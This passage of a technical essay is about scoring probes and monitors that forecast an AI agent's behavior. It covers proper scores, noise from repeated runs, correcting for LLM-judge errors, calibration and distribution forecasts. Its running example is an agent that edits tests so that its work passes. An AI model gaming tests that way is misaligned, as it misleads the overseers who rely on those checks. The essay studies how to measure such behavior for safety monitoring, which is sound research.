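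In expectation, the reported error is at least the true distance between f and p, and at most that distance plus the floor. Kortukov and colleagues reported errors of about 0.1 to 0.3, mostly against ten-run frequencies. With ten runs, the floor is at most 0.13, so a reported error of 0.1 is compatible with a perfect probe, while an error of 0.2 implies a true error of at least 0.07, and an error of 0.3 implies at least 0.17.

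Those lower limits probably understate the probes' error. The floor is close to 0.13 only when p is near 0.5, and it shrinks as p nears 0 or 1. Many of the forecasts in that study concern points late in a response, where the outcome is often already settled. Some of the reported error is noise, but I doubt that most of it is. Kortukov and colleagues published their data, so someone could check by computing the corrected squared error.

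### Clean records and weakened correlations

Ten runs without the behavior don't show that a prompt is safe. If the probability p of the behavior on each run were 0.26, it would still be absent from all ten runs about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. The 95% upper bound on p is therefore 26% after ten runs without the behavior, and still 5.8% after 50.

The correction for squared error can't help with an individual prompt that never showed the behavior in its K runs. The observed frequency q is then 0, so the correction q(1 − q)/(K − 1) is also 0, even if the true probability p is 0.05. The correction is right only on average over many prompts, because it subtracts too much for prompts that happened to show the behavior once or twice, and this offsets the prompts for which it subtracts nothing.

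Noise in q also weakens correlations. Let V be the variance of p across prompts and U the average irreducible uncertainty. If the forecasts have a Pearson correlation r with the true probabilities, their correlation with the observed frequencies will be approximately

r × √(V / (V + U/K))

In the test-editing example, V is 0.1475 and U is 0.10. Measuring frequencies from ten runs therefore reduces a correlation by only 3%, because the four groups differ so much. The loss is much greater when prompts have similar success rates. If a model succeeds in 90% of its attempts overall and the success rates of individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.1, V is 0.01 and U is 0.08. A perfect probe would then have a correlation of about 0.93 with frequencies from 50 runs, but only 0.62 with frequencies from 5.

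Lugoloobi and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.64 for two Qwen models, with 50 runs per prompt, and 0.40 to 0.58 for gpt-oss-20b, with 5 runs per prompt. The formula doesn't apply exactly to rank correlation, but noise weakens that too. Five runs also allow only six possible frequencies, so many prompts tie. The gap between the models could come from their activations, the number of runs, or both. For a fair comparison, one could pick 5 of the 50 Qwen runs at random for each prompt and recompute the correlation.

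### More prompts or more runs per prompt

A proper score remains proper with only one run per prompt, because the proofs for the Brier and log scores used single outcomes. The excess in squared error is ten times as large with one run as with ten, but it still doesn't depend on f.

However, an evaluator shouldn't substitute q for p in the divergence D, which measures the excess log score. The result is too high by about 1/(2K) unless p is close to 0 or 1. With ten runs that is 0.05, which is more than Probe S's excess of 0.038. No formula can remove this bias exactly, because the average of anything computed from K runs is a polynomial in p, and D isn't one. Averaging the log score over individual runs avoids the problem.

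Suppose the evaluator can do at most 1,000 runs in total and draws prompts at random from the four groups. The table gives the standard error (the typical size of the random error) for two estimates of Probe S's performance.

| Design | Standard error of the mean Brier score | Standard error of the corrected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 run each | 0.0078 | cannot be computed |
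| 500 prompts, 2 runs each | 0.0087 | 0.0073 |
| 100 prompts, 10 runs each | 0.0137 | 0.0043 |
| 50 prompts, 20 runs each | 0.0182 | 0.0043 |

For a fixed total number of runs, using more prompts gives a more precise estimate of the mean Brier score than repeating each prompt more times. With M prompts and K runs per prompt, the variance of the estimate is B/M + W/(MK), where B is the variance of the expected score between prompts and W is the average variance between runs of one prompt. Because MK is fixed, the second term is constant, and the first is smallest when M is as large as possible.

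The corrected squared error behaves differently because it depends on pairs of runs from the same prompt. Ten runs of one prompt give 45 pairs, while two runs of each of five prompts give only five. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) proves a similar result for repeated calls to a judge model. If the total number of calls is fixed, one part of the call noise stays constant however the calls are divided among items, while a quadratic part shrinks as each item gets more calls.

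An evaluator who only wants to compare two probes should use one run per prompt. Subtracting the probes' Brier scores on the same runs cancels the irreducible uncertainty, so the result estimates the difference in (f − p)² without any correction. Repeated runs are worthwhile when the evaluator wants to know how close a probe's forecasts come to p.

Estimating the irreducible uncertainty takes at least two runs per prompt. Two runs of one prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the estimate is half the share of prompts whose two runs disagree. In the test-editing example, the two runs would disagree on 20% of prompts, which gives the correct value of 0.10.

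Results on ordinary benchmarks also favor adding questions over repeating them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways of using a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a design that added questions first and rewordings of the prompt later. The questions accounted for 80% of the variance. Asking each question once reduced the error only until the available questions ran out. Evaluators of agents may run out of tasks quickly, since realistic ones with a resettable environment are scarce.

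Training data may call for a different balance between the number of prompts and the number of samples per prompt. In *Robust Length Prediction* (2026), predictors of answer length trained on several samples from fewer prompts matched or beat a predictor trained on one sample from every prompt. On one data set of long answers from a Qwen model, three samples from each of about 1,263 prompts gave a mean absolute error of 57.8, against 67.9 for the single-sample method on the full set. The two predictors differed in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeating prompts. Answer lengths are also occasionally extreme, so a single sample is less informative than it would be for a yes-or-no behavior.

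### When the judge is wrong

Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of runs with the behavior that the judge labels 1, and let t be its specificity, the share of runs without the behavior that it labels 0. If the true probability is p, the judge reports the behavior with probability

m = s·p + (1 − t)(1 − p)

Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and the behavior occurs in 1% of runs. The judge correctly flags 0.90% of all runs and wrongly flags another 0.99%, so the measured rate is 1.89%, nearly twice the true rate. More than half of the flagged runs don't contain the behavior. Running every prompt a thousand times would make the measured rate more precise but would not correct this error.

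*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge overstates true rates below (1 − t)/(2 − s − t) and understates those above it. For the judge described here, this threshold is 9%.

Wrong labels can also change which probe looks better. Meteorologists have the same problem when they verify forecasts of tornadoes or aircraft icing against unreliable reports. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, points out that a proper score then rewards good forecasts of the observations, not of the truth, so a forecaster who predicts the truth less well can get the better score.

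The two probes in the test-editing example come close to this. With labels from the judge described here, Probe S's expected Brier score rises from 0.1125 to 0.146 and Probe F's from 0.125 to 0.148. The gap narrows mostly because of group B2, where the agent always edits the test and Probe S correctly forecasts 1. The judge misses a tenth of those edits, so the measured frequency is 0.90, which is as close to Probe F's forecast of 0.8 as to Probe S's forecast of 1. If the judge's sensitivity fell below 88%, Probe F would get the better score.

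### Passing the forecast through the error model

One remedy from weather verification is to make the forecast predict the flawed observation. The evaluator converts the probe's forecast f into

g = s·f + (1 − t)(1 − f)

and scores g against the judge's labels. Because the same formula turns p into m, the expected Brier score becomes

m(1 − m) + J²(f − p)², where J = s + t − 1

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the behavior. As long as J isn't zero, the best forecast is again p. Probe S now scores 0.135 and Probe F 0.145, so Probe S is clearly better. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) prove the corresponding result in *Properization* for quantities such as temperature, where the evaluator adds the measurement noise to the forecast distribution before scoring it.

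The resulting score still depends on the judge's quality. If the judge's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% and the evaluator knew it, Probe S's score would rise from 0.135 to 0.148 even though the probe hadn't changed. A 2007 workshop presentation at the European weather center ECMWF made the related complaint that adding observation error to a forecast treats that error as the forecast's own.

Ferro's 2017 paper therefore proposes error-corrected scores, which estimate what the score would have been with perfect observations. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, explain the condition behind them. For either true outcome, the corrected score has to equal the ordinary score when averaged over the observer's possible errors. For a yes-or-no behavior and the Brier score, this gives two equations, and their solution is

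- if the judge reports the behavior: [t(1 − f)² − (1 − s)f²] / J
- if it doesn't: [s·f² − (1 − t)(1 − f)²] / J

With these penalties, the expected scores are again 0.1125 for Probe S and 0.125 for Probe F, whatever the judge's error rates, provided the evaluator knows them. A forecast of 0 now receives a penalty of 1.112 if the judge reports the behavior and −0.011 if it doesn't. The negative penalty offsets the unfair penalties from the judge's false positives.

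The correction makes the score accurate on average but noisier. It makes the gap between the two penalties 1/J times as large, which multiplies the variance of the score by 1/J² for a given set of labels. That factor is 1.26 for the judge in the example and 25 for a judge with J = 0.2.

Naveau and Bessac propose a lower-variance alternative that averages the ordinary score over the possible true outcomes given the observation. The method needs the distribution of the truth as well as the error rates. Long records can supply that distribution for a weather variable, but for a single prompt it is just p, which the probe is supposed to forecast. Using the base rate for every prompt would unfairly favor forecasts close to it, so I wouldn't use this method for probes.

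With K judged runs from a prompt, an evaluator can correct for both problems at once. The corrected frequency is q* = (q − (1 − t))/J, a formula that epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model judges. The squared error corrected for few runs and wrong labels is

(f − q*)² − q(1 − q) / ((K − 1)J²)

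This works only if the judge's mistakes on different runs of a prompt are independent. A judge that misreads the task will probably make the same mistake on all ten runs.

### Unknown error rates and shared mistakes

All of these corrections require s and t, and for rare behavior a small error in t can cause a large relative error in the corrected rate. If the evaluator assumes a specificity of 99% when it is 98%, the corrected rate can be 2.1% when the true rate is 1%.

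Measuring specificity precisely takes many trusted labels. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge that compared pairs of items from different peer reviews correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs. Its estimated false positive rate is 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 9%. That precision may be enough for a common outcome, but for a behavior that occurs in 1% of runs, the interval is too wide to tell whether nearly all the flagged runs are mistakes.

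Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the true rate is 1% and the judge has 99% specificity, then by their variance formula an evaluator would need about 1,000 harmless runs with human labels to estimate the rate to within 0.7 percentage points, even with unlimited judged runs. They also show how to divide the human labels between harmless and harmful runs to make the interval as short as possible. In this example, the best split is about 33 harmless runs for every harmful one, because most of the judge's errors are on harmless runs when the behavior is rare.

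In weather research, Pocernich, in *Incorporating measurement error in skill assessment*, estimated the error rates of pilots' icing reports by comparing them with more accurate data from specially equipped research aircraft. For a safety monitor, the nearest equivalent to the aircraft data is careful human review of the full run.

Error rates measured in one setting may not hold in another. Lee and colleagues prove that their correction stays valid when the mix of cases changes, if the judge's errors depend only on the true label. Fiedler (2026) tested that assumption in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* for cases where two models answer the same questions. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when it judged Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 when it judged Gemma 3 12B. The difference was much smaller in mathematics with a stronger judge. In one comparison, using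 the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better.

Given Fiedler's result, I am reluctant to reuse a judge's error rates for a new model or a new kind of task without checking them. In the test-editing example, a judge might understand routine tasks but miss subtle edits in very hard ones. Using a single average sensitivity would then correct family A too much and family B too little.

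The corrections fail more seriously when the probe has learned the judge's mistakes. They assume that the judge's label is independent of the forecast given the true outcome, which can easily be false if the probe was trained on the same judge's labels. Suppose 1% of harmless tasks require the agent to rename a test file, and the judge always mistakes this for test editing but labels every other harmless run correctly. Its specificity is 99%, as the evaluator measured. A probe trained on its labels may learn to forecast 1 for the renaming tasks, while a better probe forecasts 0. The error model converts these forecasts to 0.90 and 0.01. The judge labels the run 1, so the wrong forecast gets a penalty of 0.01 and the right one a penalty of 0.98. Ferro's error-corrected score also rates the wrong forecast as better.

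Kortukov and colleagues used the same judge model to label the training and evaluation responses for refusal. The probe's accuracy of up to 91% therefore measures how well it forecasts that judge's verdict, which may or may not be close to how well it forecasts refusal.

The safest solution is to have people label a random sample of the evaluation runs without seeing the judge's labels or the probe's forecasts. The evaluator computes the average Brier score with the judge's labels on all runs, then adds the sample's average score with human labels minus its average score with the judge's labels. This is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, which Fiedler found more stable than reusing one set of error rates across models. It doesn't require values for s and t, and it stays accurate on average even if the probe and the judge share mistakes. Lee and colleagues warn that such methods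 can become biased when the labeled cases come from a different population, so the sample has to come from the runs the evaluator is scoring.

The corrections for observation error used in weather forecasting therefore work for AI monitors only if two conditions hold. The evaluator must have measured the judge's error rates on the same model and the same kind of prompt, and the probe's forecasts must be unrelated to the judge's mistakes. A probe trained on the judge's labels may fail the second condition, so the evaluator needs to use the human-labeled sample instead.

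## Checking calibration, sharpness and resolution

A proper score measures the overall quality of a probe's forecasts but doesn't show what is wrong with them. A probe that overestimates risks can get the same score as one that doesn't distinguish risky prompts from safe ones, though they need different fixes. Meteorologists separate such faults by checking calibration, sharpness and resolution.

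A probe is calibrated if, for every forecast value f it gives, the behavior occurs in a fraction f of the cases with that forecast. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of what happens. For a yes-or-no behavior, a simple measure of sharpness is the variance of the forecasts across cases. Resolution is the variance, around the base rate, of how often the behavior occurs at each forecast value.

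The table gives these quantities for the test-editing example. It includes an extra "reversed" probe, which forecasts 1 for every routine task and 0 for every very hard one.

| Forecast | Sharpness | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.1475 | 0 | 0.1475 | 0.100 |
| Probe S | 0.187 | 0.0125 | 0.1475 | 0.1125 |
| Probe F | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.1225 | 0.125 |
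| Constant 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 |
| Reversed probe | 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.1225 | 0.85 |

None of the three properties is enough on its own. The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell prompts apart. The reversed probe is as sharp as a probe can be but wrong in 85% of runs. It also has the same resolution as Probe F, because both probes sort the tasks into the same two families and resolution does not depend on which number each family receives.

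Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. Their paper deals with forecasts of whole distributions, and much of the checking uses histograms. In one simulation, a forecaster who knew the current state of the system and one who always gave the long-run distribution both produced 90% intervals that contained about 90% of the outcomes. They differed only in sharpness, with an average interval width of 3.29 for the informed forecaster and 4.65 for the other.

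Gneiting and colleagues present the link between this principle and ideal forecasts as a conjecture. For a yes-or-no behavior, it follows from simple arithmetic. If a probe is calibrated, the behavior occurs as often as the probe forecasts, so the probe's sharpness equals its resolution. That value can't exceed the variance of the behavior probabilities, which is 0.1475 here. Probe S's forecasts have a variance of 0.187, so they are too sharp to be calibrated.

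An evaluator who runs each prompt K times can check this directly. If p is the true probability of the behavior on a prompt and q is its observed frequency, the variance of p across prompts is approximately the variance of q minus the average of q(1 − q)/(K − 1).

### Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into terms for calibration and resolution. Take all the cases with the same forecast f, and let o be the share of them that showed the behavior. The average of (f − y)² over these cases is (f − o)² + o(1 − o). If b is the base rate, the average of o(1 − o) over all cases is b(1 − b) minus the average of (o − b)². Therefore

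Brier score = average of (f − o)² − average of (o − b)² + b(1 − b)

The three terms are miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty. Many papers call the first term "reliability", although a lower value is better. Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the base rate, which here is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. It is larger than the irreducible uncertainty of 0.10 because it also includes differences between prompts, which a probe can learn.

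For Probe S the sum is 0.0125 − 0.1475 + 0.2475 = 0.1125, and for Probe F it is 0 − 0.1225 + 0.2475 = 0.125. Sharpness has no term of its own. Extra sharpness raises resolution and improves the score if it reflects real differences between cases; otherwise it raises miscalibration and worsens the score. A proper score therefore already combines calibration and sharpness. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the split to other proper scores. For the log score, Probe S has a miscalibration of 0.037, a resolution of 0.395 and an uncertainty of 0.688.

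Recalibration replaces each forecast with how often the behavior occurs when the probe gives that forecast. For Probe S, 0.1 becomes 0.2 and 0.8 becomes 0.6, which are the true probabilities, so its score falls to 0.10. Probe F is already calibrated, so its score stays at 0.125.

The decomposition can change which forecaster looks more promising. Among the solar flare forecasts described earlier, the Korean agency's had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that Trinity's forecasts had higher resolution (0.052 versus 0.035) and scored worse only because of their greater miscalibration (0.034 versus 0.007). Ideal recalibration would reverse the order, bringing Trinity's Brier score to about 0.159 and the Korean agency's to about 0.177.

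Requiring a probe to pass a calibration test can lead to choosing a worse probe. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, compared two models that forecast the daily variance of a stock index future. A standard test rejected the calibration of the model with the clearly better average score (1.775 against 2.522, where lower is better) with p = 0.001, while the worse model passed with p = 0.991. A safety team that required probes to pass such a test could discard its best one. A large test set would make this more likely, because even a tiny miscalibration would become statistically significant.

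Poor resolution can also come from the training data, in which case calibration won't fix it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, trained linear probes to tell whether a passage contains the answer to a question. These probes don't forecast the model's behavior, because their labels describe the passage, but the same statistics apply. They trained one version on unanswerable questions with their original passages and another on the same questions with the passages deleted. They then calibrated both versions on the same separate examples.

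On new articles, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probe version that kept the passages had a Brier score of 0.088, and the version without them had a score of 0.106. Their miscalibration differed by only 0.002, while their resolution differed by 0.015. Deleting the passages had left the second probe less able to separate the cases, and calibration couldn't restore that ability.

### Reliability diagrams

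A reliability diagram plots the forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated probe's points lie on the diagonal. The probe overstates the probability where its points fall below the diagonal and understates it where they fall above. Probe S's points are (0, 0), (0.1, 0.2), (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 1). It understates the probability when it forecasts 0.1 and overstates it when it forecasts 0.8, which is typical of a probe that is too sharp. A histogram of the forecasts belongs beneath the diagram, because a probe that always forecasts the base rate would otherwise look perfect, with a single point on the diagonal.

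If the labels come from an imperfect judge, the diagonal is the wrong reference. With the previous section's judge, which has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, a perfect probe's points lie on a line that rises from 0.01 to 0.90. Comparing those points with the diagonal would wrongly make the probe look overconfident.

A real probe seldom gives exactly the same forecast twice, so evaluators usually sort forecasts into bins and plot one point per bin. Suppose an evaluator uses two bins for Probe S, one below 0.5 and one above. The average forecasts are 0.05 and 0.9 and the frequencies are 0.1 and 0.8, so the miscalibration appears to be 0.00625, half its true value. Murphy's terms also no longer add up to the actual score of 0.1125, but to 0.13125.

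Using more bins doesn't solve the problem, because each bin then holds fewer cases and its frequency becomes noisier. Dimitriadis and colleagues plot the same 86 forecasts of rain at Niamey in Niger with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the curves are very different.

### Pooling adjacent violators

Dimitriadis and colleagues introduced the CORP method in 2020 to avoid choosing bins by hand. The name stands for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. The method assumes only that the event does not become less frequent as the forecast rises. The best-fitting curve under this assumption is an isotonic regression, which the algorithm finds by averaging neighboring values that violate the assumption.

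The table works through eight runs, each from a different prompt, in order of forecast.

| Forecast | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pool 0.10 and 0.20 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 0.35 to the pool | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pool 0.50 and 0.60 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

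The outcome at 0.10 is higher than the one at 0.20, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, 1/2. This is still higher than the outcome of 0 at 0.35, so that run joins the pool and the average falls to 1/3. The outcomes at 0.50 and 0.60 are also out of order, so the algorithm replaces both with 1/2. The values now never decrease as the forecast increases, so the algorithm stops. Plotting these values against the forecasts gives the CORP diagram, in which each flat stretch is a bin determined by the data.

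The decomposition uses three Brier scores. The original forecasts score 0.2034, the pooled values score 0.1458, and a constant forecast of the base rate, 0.5, scores 0.25. Miscalibration is 0.2034 − 0.1458 = 0.0576, resolution is 0.25 − 0.1458 = 0.1042, and uncertainty is 0.25. Miscalibration minus resolution plus uncertainty always equals the original score exactly, and none of the three terms is ever negative.

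These terms equal Murphy's when the observed frequencies never fall as the forecast rises, as with Probes S and F. For the reversed probe, CORP pools all the forecasts into a single value of 0.45, so its resolution is 0 instead of Murphy's 0.1225. CORP's value seems the better description, since a probe shouldn't get credit for a reversed ranking.

A curve may leave the diagonal by chance, so Dimitriadis and colleagues add uncertainty bands. To build a consistency band, the evaluator assumes that the forecasts are calibrated, repeatedly simulates outcomes with those probabilities and recomputes the curve, then marks the range that holds 90% of the results at each forecast value. If the real curve leaves this band, chance is an unlikely explanation. A confidence band surrounds the estimated curve and shows which true frequencies are compatible with the data.

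Both bands assume independent cases. The method carries over from weather forecasts unchanged if each prompt is run once, but it needs a correction if each prompt is run several times. Half of the prompts for which Probe F forecasts 0.8 have a behavior probability of 0.6, and half have one of 1.0. With ten runs per prompt, the standard deviation of the observed frequency is then 1.8 times what it would be if all the runs were independent, so an ordinary band would be too narrow. The evaluator should resample whole prompts, with all their runs, and build a confidence band from the results. Zhang and colleagues similarly resampled whole articles instead of single questions.

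### Information that the probe discards

Murphy's resolution measures what a probe distinguishes but doesn't show how much more there was to distinguish. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, make that visible. In the notation used here, their decomposition for the Brier score is

Brier score = average of (f − o)² + average of (o − p)² + average of p(1 − p)

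The three terms are miscalibration, information loss and irreducible uncertainty. Information loss arises when a probe gives the same forecast to prompts with different behavior probabilities. The terms are 0.0125, 0 and 0.10 for Probe S, and 0, 0.025 and 0.10 for Probe F. Recalibration can remove only the miscalibration, so it can improve Probe S's forecasts but not Probe F's.

In a simulation with known probabilities, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado found that recalibration brought miscalibration close to zero but left information loss almost unchanged. Adding a second input variable reduced the loss substantially, while rounding the predictor's output to a few levels increased it.

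Their result also covers a chain of steps, each of which may lose information. A probe's forecast comes from such a chain, in which the prompt produces an activation and the probe reduces that activation to a single number. Let a be the behavior probability given only the activation. The total information loss is then the average of (o − a)², which measures what the probe discards, plus the average of (a − p)², which measures what the activation never contained.

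If the activation that Probe F reads differs between groups B1 and B2 in a way that a linear formula can't use, a more flexible probe could separate the groups. If the activation is the same for both groups, no probe that reads it can separate them, and the developer has to try another layer or token. In practice a is unknown, so the developer can only train a larger probe and see whether the loss shrinks. If it doesn't, the activation may lack the information, or the larger probe may have had too few training prompts.

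This decomposition works better for language models than for weather, because an evaluator who can rerun prompts has direct evidence about the true probability p. Outside simulations, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado need a stand-in for p, such as a powerful reference model. With reruns, the squared error, corrected for the small number of runs, estimates the average of (f − p)². That average is the sum of miscalibration and information loss, so subtracting the miscalibration gives the information loss.

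Combining probes can reduce information loss but also create miscalibration. In an example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, two calibrated predictors each forecast 0.25 or 0.75, and all four combinations are equally common. The event never happens when both forecast 0.25, always happens when both forecast 0.75, and happens half the time when they disagree. Their average is miscalibrated because it is 0.25 when the event never happens and 0.75 when it always does. Its Brier score is still 0.156, better than the 0.1875 of either predictor, and recalibration lowers it to 0.125. A developer who averages probes from several layers should therefore recalibrate the average, even if each probe was already calibrated.

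### Bias in small samples

Estimates of miscalibration are too high in small samples. Suppose an evaluator has one run from each of 40 prompts, and Probe F forecast 0.1 for 20 of them and 0.8 for the other 20. The two observed frequencies differ from the true ones by chance, so the estimated miscalibration averages 0.006, although the true value is 0. For Probe S, with ten runs at each of its four forecast values, the estimate averages 0.0225 instead of 0.0125. The excess grows with the number of distinct forecast values or bins.

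Ferro and Fricker (2012) show that the standard decomposition also underestimates uncertainty and can either overestimate or underestimate resolution. They prove that no unbiased decomposition exists, though a correction can reduce the bias. If n runs share a forecast f and the behavior occurs in a fraction o of them, subtracting o(1 − o)/(n − 1) from (f − o)² removes the upward bias at that forecast value. The correction needs at least two runs with the same forecast, which seldom occur with a real probe unless the evaluator reruns prompts or bins the forecasts.

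Bröcker's *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2012) warns that the same bias makes recalibration look more powerful than it is. In the eight-run table, the pooled values score 0.146 partly because they were fitted to the same outcomes they are scored on, so we should not expect them to score as well on new runs.

Dimitriadis and Puke avoid isotonic regression for this reason and fit a straight line from forecasts to outcomes. A calibrated probe has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Probe S has a slope of 0.86 and an intercept of 0.04, and a slope below 1 is another sign of excess sharpness. Fitting a line requires estimating only two numbers, so the result is much steadier, but it misses errors that don't follow a line. Correcting Probe S's forecasts with the line would remove only about a third of their miscalibration.

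The straight line also allows significance tests for each term. In surveys of expected US inflation, Dimitriadis and Puke found that professional forecasters and consumers were similarly calibrated but differed significantly in resolution, even though comparisons of their overall scores typically show no significant difference. Two probes compared on a few hundred prompts may likewise differ significantly in one term but not in overall score.

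### Calibration within subgroups

A probe that is calibrated over a whole population can still be miscalibrated in every part of it. The constant forecast of 0.45 is 0.35 too high for family A and 0.35 too low for family B. Probe F is right on average for each family but wrong for every group within it. These errors are another way to describe its information loss.

Gneiting and colleagues call calibration complete if it holds for every subsequence of cases. Only a probe that forecasts p exactly for every prompt could be calibrated in every subgroup of prompts, so complete calibration is too strict a requirement. An evaluator can instead choose the subgroups where a wrong probability would do the most harm, such as tasks that give the agent access to a production system, and draw a separate reliability diagram for each. The evaluator must choose these subgroups before seeing the results,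 because in tests of 20 subgroups at the 10% level, about two will fail by chance even if the probe is calibrated in all of them.

Resolution needs the same check. Probe F's resolution is 0.1225 overall but 0 within each family, because it gives every task in a family the same forecast. Pooling different behaviors can mislead in the same way, since a probe gains resolution merely by giving higher forecasts for the more common behavior. Prati and Johari (2026) write the decomposition separately for each label in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, which avoids the problem for a monitor that covers several behaviors.

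If the subgroups are known before the run, the developer can fit a separate recalibration for each. This adds information that the probe's output lacks. Recalibrating the constant forecast by family would turn it into Probe F and improve its Brier score from 0.2475 to 0.125.

### Recalibration on held-out prompts

Linear probes are often too sharp on new prompts. An activation may hold thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on a few hundred prompts can often separate its training examples perfectly, and training then pushes its forecasts towards 0 and 1. Recalibrating the probe on the same prompts would change its forecasts little.

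The developer therefore needs three separate sets of prompts, one to train the probe, one to fit the recalibration and one to score the result. All runs from a prompt must stay in the same set. Zhang and colleagues also kept all questions about an article in the same set, since such questions resemble each other.

The simplest recalibration changes only two numbers. If z is the probe's output before it becomes a probability, the new forecast is

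f = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αz + β)))

with α and β fitted on the held-out prompts. An α below 1 pulls exaggerated forecasts back towards the middle. As long as α is positive, the order of the forecasts stays the same, and so does the AUROC. Isotonic regression can correct errors of more complicated shapes but needs more data.

Histogram binning, which replaces every forecast in a bin with the bin's observed frequency, is riskier. With one bin below 0.5 and one above, it would turn Probe S's forecasts into Probe F's. Miscalibration would fall from 0.0125 to 0, but the Brier score would rise from 0.1125 to 0.125.

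*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) reports the same effect on a larger scale. An earlier study of image classifiers had judged a form of histogram binning best because it gave the lowest calibration error. Resin reanalyzed those forecasts and found that the method had more than doubled both the Brier score and the number of misclassified images. Isotonic regression did much better. The best results came from smoothing its steps into sloping lines, so that forecasts within a step stayed distinct, and rescaling the class probabilities to sum to 1.

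Even isotonic regression can do harm when data are scarce. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado applied it to four predictors of credit risk over 100 random splits of the data. On average, recalibration slightly worsened the Brier score of all four and clearly worsened the log score, which rose from 0.50 to 0.60 for an average of two models. Forecasts at or near 0 and 1 probably caused much of the damage. In the eight-run table, a single harmless run turns a forecast of 0.05 into 0, which risks an infinite log score.

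A developer should therefore keep the recalibration only if it improves a proper score on the third set of prompts. The two-number formula is safer when there are few prompts. With any method, the result holds only for the population and sampling settings of the held-out prompts, and it may not hold on new traffic.

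## Scoring forecasts of a whole distribution

A monitor may need to forecast a quantity, such as how many unsafe edits an agent will make or how long an answer will be. An average can be misleading. Suppose that on one prompt an agent makes either no unsafe edits or ten, with equal probability. The average is five, so an operator who plans for "about five" is planning for an outcome that never occurs.

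A distribution forecast assigns a probability to every possible value. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the most popular score in meteorology for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For an outcome y it is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity is at most x, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is at most x and 0 otherwise. Like the ranked probability score, it adds up Brier scores for the events "at most x", but over every threshold x instead of a few levels. For whole numbers, the two scores are equal if each number is a level. The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

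An equivalent formula is easier to compute:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second term rewards spread. Without that term, the best forecast would always be a single number.

If the forecast is fixed at 5, every draw is 5 away from the outcome and the draws don't differ from each other, so the score is 5. If the forecast is split evenly between 0 and 10, a draw matches the outcome half the time and misses by 10 otherwise, so the first term is again 5. Two draws also differ by 10 half the time, so their average difference is 5. The second term is half of that, and the score is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5.

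| Forecast | Average CRPS | Excess over a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Every whole number from 0 to 10 equally likely | 3.18 | 0.68 |
| Bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 5 | 3.01 | 0.51 |
| 0 or 10, equally likely | 2.5 | 0 |

All four forecasts have the right mean, so a score that uses only the mean can't distinguish them. The bell curve also has the right standard deviation, but its most likely value is still 5.

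The CRPS applies to language models unchanged. It is measured in edits or tokens, so a 10% error on a 1,000-token answer counts twenty times as much as a 10% error on a 50-token answer. An evaluator who cares about relative errors can score the logarithm of the length instead, but has to choose between the two scales before seeing the results.

The log score can also be used for forecasts of quantities, but it needs a probability density, which many forecasters don't supply. Waghmare and Ziegel note that it also harshly penalizes forecasts that give the outcome a low density, even if they put most of their probability nearby.

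### Subtracting the agent's own randomness

A perfect forecast scores 2.5 in the example because the agent's behavior is random. This irreducible part is half the average absolute difference between two runs of the prompt. Subtracting it from the average CRPS leaves

E|X − Y| − ½E|X − X′| − ½E|Y − Y′| = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx

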